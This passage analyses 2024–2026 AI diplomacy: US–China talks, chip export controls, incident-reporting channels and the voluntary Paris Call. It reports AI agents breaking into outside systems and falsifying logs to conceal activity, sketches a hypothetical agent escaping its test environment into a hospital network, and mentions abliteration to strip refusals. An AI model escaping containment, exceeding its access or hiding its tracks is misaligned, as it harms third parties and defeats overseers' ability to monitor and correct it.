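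OhmyNews reads the Chinese replies as an objection to American companies deciding how fast AI may develop, and Amodei's terms for a slowdown make that reading plausible. He thinks the United States can slow down only as far as its lead over China allows. He therefore wants to widen that lead by banning sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres, and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义* reports his estimate that such measures could widen the American lead considerably within three to five years. Amodei also proposed that the two countries discuss AI safety.

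China has an obvious reason to reject a proposal that requires it to fall further behind before anyone slows down. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Four days before the essay appeared, three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry answered that developers everywhere use the technique, threatened to retaliate if Washington used the charge against Chinese companies, and said it still wanted talks. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance had already argued that American controls had shifted from targeting individual companies to targeting China's ability to build frontier AI. From that point of view, a slowdown paired with tighter controls looks like another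 such restriction.

### How large the American lead is

In Amodei's view, America can slow down only as far as its lead allows, so the size of that lead matters. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, puts the best open-weight models, many of them made by Chinese companies, about four months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks but warned against generalising to other abilities. KPBS reports that by some measures Chinese models are as capable as American ones.

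All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, so they miss whatever American companies use internally before release. A developer can also tune a model to do well on a known test, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. And a four-month lag is a larger difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly.

If Chinese developers kept up their current pace, a four-month lead would let American companies pause for about four months before open-weight models caught up. But if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, as the US agencies allege, a pause would slow them down too, because they would have fewer new models to learn from. American officials who consider distillation a major cause of Chinese progress therefore have less reason to fear that China would overtake the United States during a pause.

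A small gap also makes agreement harder. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the National Security Council, said on a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

### Diplomacy, or a concern that ranks second?

China's safety language may mainly be diplomacy. WAICO draws its members largely from the developing world, where Di wants China to win customers. Xi's July speech mentioned human control alongside training places and a complaint about national security, and the Action Plan calls for removing technology barriers, which would help Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips. Talking about safety without setting thresholds requires China to give up nothing and makes Washington look irresponsible.

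But diplomacy does not easily explain what Chinese officials do at home or in private channels. In an essay that China's internet regulator published, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called on 13 September for a "safety barrier" around AI and closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing power, and civilian and military uses. Beijing also agreed with Washington that month on a channel for warnings about AI incidents, although this does not win it support in the developing world. When a journalist asked whether this was closer to the American approach than to China's, Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel but said China also wanted direct talks, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路*.

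Chinese scholars mostly describe China's concern about AI safety as real. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lianhe Zaobao that China and the US disagree less about whether AI needs safety than about who defines the rules and how safety relates to development. He would start with a few verifiable risks that neither side wants. Zhu Feida of Singapore Management University said China takes the dangers of models seriously but resents being described as a danger itself. Tsinghua CISS, the university's security centre, adds that China has a self-interested reason to care, because a government may mistake another country's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Scholars in China seldom contradict their government openly on such questions, so their agreement with it is less informative than their specific proposals.

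Western opinion is divided as well. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives reasons for hope, including China's signature of the Bletchley Declaration and its creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international halt to superintelligence development and so has reason to hope the signals are sincere. Americans who doubt them might consider how Beijing sees the United States. Xiao argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that Washington has itself moved from AI safety towards strategic competition.

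On balance, the evidence suggests that the Chinese government is really concerned about AI's dangers but gives catching up with the United States a higher priority. Its concern may also differ from Amodei's. EFE describes Chen's warning as part of growing unease about political and social risks as well as technological ones, and China's binding rules concentrate on content. A government can sincerely worry about AI that spreads forbidden ideas, or about foreign AI, and pay much less attention to the risk of a Chinese model resisting its developers.

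Actions in which China gives something up would be better evidence than further statements. The strongest evidence would be regulators holding back an open-weight release because the model had failed a test for biological or cyber risk, since China would lose users in a market it wants to win. Requiring developers to report serious incidents would also be informative. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need mandatory reporting before an incident channel could work. If Beijing introduces it and applies it to accidents inside Chinese laboratories, it will have accepted burdens that a diplomatic campaign does not require. If WAICO funds courses and data centres but no model testing, the diplomatic explanation becomes more convincing.

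If Washington relaxed its export controls and Chinese officials then stopped talking about human control of AI, their safety language would look like a bargaining tool.

An actual offer from the United States would be the best test of whether China would slow down too. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the belief that China would keep racing if America slowed down "complete BS". Many people at American developers assume that China would keep racing. Nobody has tested either belief, because the slowdown proposed in September came with measures to keep China behind, and Washington has not offered one that would bind both countries equally.

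## The US–China talks on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on the dangers of AI in May 2024 and did not hold another round for more than two years. Neither government has publicly offered to slow AI development. They have agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, that officials should meet to exchange views, and that each side should warn the other of serious AI incidents. None of these agreements limits AI developers, but direct talks are one of the few official ways for each side to learn what the other is doing.

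### Geneva and Lima

The two governments recognized in November 2023 that they needed formal talks on AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*, 2024), but it produced no substantive agreement.

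The choice of delegates was part of the problem. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two sides also had different aims, with China treating the talks as one more way to stabilize relations, much like earlier climate talks, and the Americans treating them as a specialized channel for managing risk.

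The two governments later agreed to arrange a second round, according to a Chinese account in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The second round never took place under President Biden.

Biden and Xi reached one agreement when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It was probably shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, since neither government had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine. It would also be hard to check, because an outsider cannot tell whether a leader is making the decision or just approving whatever a computer recommends. The agreement concerns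 armed forces, so it required nothing of the companies that train frontier models.

The Geneva channel did not continue under the Trump administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the US had staffed the channel. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled urging the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he says the team took a far more laissez-faire view and "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

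### Why the talks resumed

The debut of Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026 changed the administration's mind. The model was very good at finding weaknesses in software, which alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication for AI like those it already had in other areas.

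A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed at the Beijing summit that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. His statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), did not include a date or an agenda for the dialogue.

The first meeting was another four months away. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the US side, according to a Reuters report summarized in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected little more than agreement on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

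With the finance minister in charge, AI became part of the trade talks. Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and mentions the AI discussion in one sentence. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, had called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

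Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told ThePrint that the Chinese side had also expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models sufficiently. The concern was fair, since American AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer.

### The two texts of September

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. The White House published its account of the results that night, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

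| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
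| Incident channel | An agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The texts are so close that the two governments must have worked from a common draft. The main difference is the name of the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese passage refers only to AI. The dispute is trivial, but if two governments can publish different accounts of a name within a day of agreeing on it, they could easily disagree about what counts as an "incident", which neither text defines.

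Berkowitz points out that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would owe the other. Neither passage names an office to run the channel, sets a deadline for a warning, or mentions limits on development.

Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the summit was useful because it set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But VOA reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that these limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

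### What Bessent promised before Shenzhen

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel to report serious incidents.

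Every item on this list involves sharing information, and a government can do all of it without limiting how fast its developers train models. Bessent told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, describes the dialogue as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development". That wording is the article's, but it is consistent with what Bessent said.

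The exchange on testing is the part most likely to affect developers. If testers in one country learned that a laboratory in the other had a good way to detect deception in a model, developers in both countries could adopt it without waiting for a treaty. But governments may hesitate to describe their best cyber tests, because a test of whether a model can break into a system also shows which attacks the test's designers know about.

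### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They had trade, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan to discuss as well as AI, so they cannot have discussed AI in depth. Accounts of what they agreed differ considerably.

The Chinese account, which Global Times carried, includes Xi's call for coordination and human control but does not mention an agreement on guardrails or weapons.

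BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the same day that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". This is weak evidence because BigGo is a news aggregator. It also reported that the two sides had agreed to maintain their trade truce, but Reuters reported two days later that the truce's fate seemed to depend on their next meeting.

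Trump used a similar phrase the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. If he meant what he told reporters, his refusal of "globalist" rules at APEC does not extend to a deal between two governments, and there is slightly more room for a narrow agreement than that speech suggested.

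Bessent made the most specific claim, also on 20 November. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both versions. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing a target, while a rule about major actions might cover only the order to start a war. Either would go beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Both presidents affirmed the principle in Lima, but so far the only source for this agreement is one American official.

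It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Both September texts included a commitment to hold it, and VOA expected it around the time of the APEC summit. Global Times, KJZZ and AsiaOne describe the leaders' meeting without mentioning a separate session. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. If neither is true, the two sides missed the only deadline they had set.

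The next opportunity was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026. They also had tariff cuts to settle there, and a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027.

### What an incident channel needs

A channel is meant to keep one country from mistaking another's AI accident for an attack, which Tsinghua CISS fears could happen. A phone line alone would do little to prevent this, because a government cannot warn others of an accident it has not heard about.

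Triolo puts mandatory domestic reporting first because a company that has just broken into somebody's network has strong reasons to keep quiet. The four promises in the White House accord do not include reporting to the government.

Next the governments would need a common threshold for notifying each other. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would have had to notify Beijing about any Chinese organization among the more than 100 that OpenAI informed in 2026, while under Chan's it might not have had to send any notices. A low threshold could hide important warnings among minor ones, and a high one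 might leave the channel unused for so long that nobody trusts it in a crisis.

Somebody must also be able to understand the reports, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff for this, either in the existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and the staff would have to tell these apart quickly. She says both leaders should be told fast if an incident involved nuclear command systems.

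The last requirement is protection for secrets, which Triolo thinks the channel needs in order to last. To explain an accident fully, a company might have to reveal an unreleased model's abilities or an unpatched software flaw that the receiving government could use for spying. The two sides would therefore need to agree in advance on what a notice must contain and what it may leave out.

### An agent in a foreign hospital

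Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent when it escapes its restricted environment and enters a Chinese hospital's network. The agent changes a setting there, and the system that schedules operations fails. With a working channel, events might run as follows.

1. **Detection.** The hospital's technicians see an intruder sending commands from servers in the United States, but they cannot tell whether it is a person or a machine. The developer's monitoring software flags the agent's outside connections. This could take a long time if the agent hides its tracks. VOA, citing Reuters, says the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.
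2. **Containment.** The developer shuts down the agent, cancels any passwords it obtained and preserves the records.
3. **The company's report.** A law or regulation gives the developer a fixed number of hours to tell the US government. Without one, its lawyers may prefer to wait until they know how much the company might owe.
4. **Assessment.** Government specialists check the records, identify the victim and apply the threshold. The failure of the scheduling system would satisfy Chan's test. If the agent had only read files, it would satisfy Triolo's but not Chan's.
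5. **Notification.** The American contact office tells its Chinese counterpart when the agent entered, which addresses it used, what it changed and how to undo the damage. It says that the agent has stopped, and leaves out how the model works.
6. **Confirmation.** Chinese officials pass this to the hospital, whose technicians compare it with their own records and report back.

The Chinese officials might not believe the notice, because a government that had ordered the attack could also blame a runaway agent. Suppose they first think the intrusion was 80 percent likely to be deliberate, and expect Washington to send such a notice after 90 percent of real accidents but only 10 percent of deliberate attacks. The notice then lowers their estimate to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 31 percent. If they think Washington would send the same notice after half of its deliberate attacks,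 their estimate falls only to 69 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a notice must be hard to fake. It will be more convincing if it comes before the hospital complains and includes details that the technicians can check. A history of honest notices about small accidents would also help, which is a reason to set a fairly low threshold for sending them.

The procedure also assumes that a developer is running the agent. If an unknown person had built the agent on an open-weight model, no company would be monitoring it or have anything to report. Since Chinese developers rely heavily on open-weight releases, a channel based on company reports could miss many incidents involving Chinese models.

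### The November rule on overseas data centres

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its export controls. Earlier rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country. The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau is part of the Commerce Department, but it says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

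Under the main test described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain customers access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit applies to the total across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between buildings.

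The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The figures are compatible because they work out to about 16,000 units for each older chip and 36,000 for each newer one.

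The rule also covers chips already installed in data centres. An operator needs permission to start renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

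This rule is stricter than anything in the US–China dialogue. It is legally binding, with a numerical threshold and an enforcement agency. But one country imposed it on another's companies, and it sets no safety requirements for training models.

Beijing objected at once. On 17 November a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the measures violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures" in response, VOA reported. The Commerce Ministry also warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met.

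### Do the controls undermine the talks or make them possible?

Those who think the chip controls destroy trust can argue that a new restriction in the week of a summit suggests Washington means to win, which makes American restraint harder to believe in. Brookings lists the relationship between the dialogue and the controls among the issues the two sides still need to address.

The export controls could also make Chinese companies less willing to report accidents. An honest report might reveal that a model had been running on American chips rented in a third country, and the Treasury, which leads the dialogue, helped write the rule against such rentals. An American promise not to use incident reports to enforce the controls would reduce the problem, but officials might find it hard to ignore evidence of a violation.

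Bessent has argued that the American lead in AI gives Washington leverage with China. In May he said he did not think there would be any discussions with China on AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The Miami Herald reports that he put the American lead at only three to six months. If he is right about both, measures that protect the lead also preserve China's reason to talk. Washington could also offer to relax controls in exchange for a safety commitment.

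The history of the talks doesn't fit the strong version of either argument. American chip controls were already in force when the two sides met in Geneva. The dialogue lapsed after a change of president in Washington and revived because both governments were alarmed about Mythos. In November, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI two days after his ministries had protested against the new rule, so the damage to trust was not enough to end talks that require so little. As for the other argument, neither government has publicly linked a safety commitment to any relaxation of the controls. The rule may not have been a negotiating move at all. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributed it to the controversy that had just led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign.

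US leverage from chip export controls may also fade as China develops its own chips. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they may buy under licence, because they were developing domestic alternatives. He thought these were probably many years behind. If the gap is smaller than he thought, Washington has less time to trade looser controls for concessions.

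The controls and the talks would conflict much more if the two sides discussed limits on development. China loses little by comparing test methods while the controls stay in place. But a joint cap on training would revive China's objection to Amodei's plan, and Beijing would probably demand better access to chips in return. Trump has shown little interest in granting that access. On 20 November he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell it none.

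## The Paris Call and the United Nations process

Other governments do not take part in the talks between Washington and Beijing, although an American or Chinese model that escapes its testers' control can do damage in their countries too. Some have tried to set their own terms. On 9 November 2026, ten days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, President Macron of France brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a voluntary declaration that governments and companies signed. It concentrates on frontier models, unlike the broader Paris statement that Washington refused to sign in 2025.

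The French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first declaration to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response to frontier risks, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper. That somewhat overstates its novelty, since sixteen companies had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian prime minister's office named only six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026).

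The shorter list is almost certainly right. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that his country had decided not to sign, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The nine names on the Dutch list also exactly match France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so somebody probably copied the attendance list. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) mentions that the prime minister joined the call and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, but it doesn't mention a signature.

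Ten companies signed the Call, according to the Canadian list: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI. Five of the ten had also signed at Seoul. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another signatory. Four civil-society organizations also signed, including LawZero, which the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. The Call remains open to new signatories.

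*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. No Chinese company is on either list. The US did take part in the meeting, through Treasury Secretary Bessent.

Washington had already turned down a narrower French proposal. Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, told the French Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings in September and October to set up a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The other six members were ready for a joint statement, but the Americans wanted to wait for their own assessment. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe report, cites an anonymous American official who called the plan vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France intended to try again in December.

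Japan's absence is harder to explain as hostility to safety rules. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Paris meeting that loss of control over frontier AI had become a security problem, and she wanted international discussion of how to supervise it. Kihara said Japan did not yet want to prejudge any particular approach, according to the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* notes that Japan also hopes to host an AI summit soon. Japan may prefer not to commit to an approach until then.

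### What the signatories promised

Because the Call is voluntary, its choice of verbs matters. Signatories "commit" to an act in some clauses but only "recognize" that an act would be useful in others.

| Subject | Promise | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | To establish one | Only after somebody publishes it |
| Test results | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Partly |
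| Safety standards | To comply with those that national authorities set or recognize | Only where such standards exist |
| Independent evaluation | To support it "where appropriate" | Hardly |
| Shutdown mechanisms | To build them, including for training and internal use | No, without access to the company |
| Liability | None; policymakers "recognize the need" for clear law | There is no act to check |
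| Incident warnings | A general commitment to early warning systems | No |
| Whistleblowers | To offer them confidential channels | Yes |

The common evaluation framework that the signatories promised in Paris would cover misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk that people lose control of a model. The signatories did not name anyone to write it or set a deadline. Governments and companies had already made a similar promise three years earlier, at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Under a plan that the UK government called ground-breaking, they agreed to test models before and after release and to work towards shared standards "in due course".

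The promise to publish results is more useful. The signatories agreed to create a public repository for "non-sensitive" material, which could include benchmarking tools, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, points out that a standard format would let people compare models instead of relying on companies' cryptic warnings. Anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and which companies have results in it. But nobody has defined "non-sensitive", and companies have an obvious reason to call embarrassing results sensitive.

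The clause on standards has the strongest language. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, including training, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious national authority is American, and Trump's June order made the federal testing scheme voluntary. Strict compliance requires nothing of a company if its government has set no standard. The clause therefore only adds force to rules that already exist, mostly in Europe and some US states.

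A later clause also softens the promise of independent evaluation. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives evaluators the same access as last year can claim to have kept the promise.

TheFAIL-safe commitment is more concrete. Developers committed to having fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down a model, even during training or internal use. Unlike the June order, this would have applied to the summer's accidents during testing. However, the developers named no test result that would oblige them to use the mechanisms, and they did not repeat the Seoul promise to stop developing a model whose risks they cannot contain. OpenAI had already shown in September that it could halt its own training, so the clause may require little new from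 OpenAI, at least.

The commitment also covers only operations the developer controls, which excludes copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which edits a model's parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but promise no specific action against it.

ABC Color's summary overstates the Call's text on liability, reporting that policymakers committed to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. In the official English text, they only recognize the need for legal frameworks that do this, including when harm crosses a border. The Call would not help an Australian agency get compensation from OpenAI.

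The details of the incident clause also fall short of its opening. The signatories first commit to early warning systems, but then only recognize the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no threshold or deadline for a warning and name no office to receive it. Le Hénanff's proposed G7 group would have been such a mechanism, and the American refusal may explain why the Paris text went no further than exploring one.

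Governments promised to offer secure channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This promise is the easiest to check, because a researcher in Ottawa or Paris will be able to find out whether such a channel exists. A working channel could alert officials to a broken promise that no outside test would reveal, though protecting the job of a researcher who reports one will usually take a law.

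### Does the Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety nonprofit, made that complaint the day after the signing. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, Stanciuc notes, so each company can still decide for itself what is too dangerous. A year earlier, CeSIA had helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions for every advanced developer. CeSIA (2025) argued then that separate national efforts could not manage a technology that crosses borders.

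Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the statement contains what is needed but "will never work" without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards have not worked before. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments or how far they could succeed without the United States and China.

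Comparison with an earlier text supports the critics. On 21 September, seven weeks before the Paris meeting, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. Twenty-two leaders signed it, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore, but again not those of the United States or China. According to Biometric Update, the signatories wanted companies to face mandatory testing before deployment and to give evaluators enough access to do their work. The November text, which companies had to sign, supports evaluation only "where appropriate". The weaker wording was probably necessary to get OpenAI and Anthropic to sign.

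In an interview before the meeting, Macron said France would promote European regulation and push the Americans, Canadians and others to follow, which he described as the start of regulation for frontier AI (Journal du Net, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants*, 2026). The interview was mostly about children, and Macron said companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before a model reaches young users. The Paris Call has no equivalent for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

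Standards can spread without the US government's approval. Several American companies signed the Call although their government did not, and a developer that formats its results for France can send the same file to Japan. But as Biometric Update explains, technical standards cannot determine who must follow them, who inspects, or what the consequences of failure are. Governments have to decide these things, and the World Bank has advised them not to wait for the standards to mature.

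Shared results could also make some existing promises more credible. Anthropic's promise to delay, for example, depends partly on evidence that its competitors are safe. A common repository could supply some of that evidence about OpenAI, but not about Google, Meta or DeepSeek unless they joined or somebody else tested their models.

### The institutes that would do the testing

The signatories of the Call expect an existing network to help make tests comparable. Governments agreed at Seoul to link their AI safety institutes, and they established the network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to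 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from theirs.

Test results are hard to compare across institutes because a model may fail a hacking task on its first attempt and succeed on its tenth, or succeed only with better software tools. Two institutes could therefore test the same model and report very different levels of danger. If they agree on the tasks, the number of attempts and the tools, officials in Ottawa can use a result from Singapore in their decisions, and smaller countries can use tests they could not afford to design.

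American officials can contribute to this work because the United States belongs to the network, even though it refused to join the G7 group or sign the Call. China is not a member. Of the six governments that signed in Paris, Canada and France are members, Finland and the Netherlands are represented through the European Union, and Norway and Bahrain are not members. Britain, which coordinates the network, is not on the reliable list of signatories.

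The members can exchange methods, but the network gives them no right to enter a company or see an unreleased model. An institute needs the developer's consent or a national law to do either. Testing also has scientific limits. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute thought capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain. Better tests might detect this, but somebody would still have to decide how to respond.

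### What middle powers can offer or withhold

Middle powers here are countries that matter to the AI industry but do not host its leading developers. Their restraint would achieve little, as Fudenberg and Koh found for any follower in the race, so their influence depends on what the leaders want from them.

Markets are the most familiar source of influence. A government can refuse to let a company sell a model until independent evaluators have tested it, and a group of governments can make the lost sales large enough to matter. But these governments also need the models, and it is difficult to threaten a supplier while asking it for early access. A country that shuts out the best models may also weaken its own defences. Burnham blamed an AI-assisted cyberattack for taking services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline in November. In September he had announced a partnership with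 the United States to protect critical infrastructure, and said he wanted global standards to secure the transparency and access that Britain needs to prepare, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*.

Chip-making equipment would give one signatory, the Netherlands, far more power. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In principle, the Dutch government could allow sales only to chipmakers whose customers accept safety inspections, though it has not threatened to do so. Such a restriction would take effect slowly because chips already installed would keep working, and it would also affect phones and cars, whose chips are made in the same factories. ASML also depends on American components, so Washington could retaliate against the company.

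**Data-centre sites** are easier to use selectively. A host government could make inspection of large training runs a condition of connecting a site to the grid. France has reserved 25 gigawatts for data-centre projects, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025, according to a statement by Macron reproduced by the Greek news site Enikos. That would attract developers short of power. But developers can choose another country, and governments that want the investment will be tempted to weaken their conditions to compete for it.

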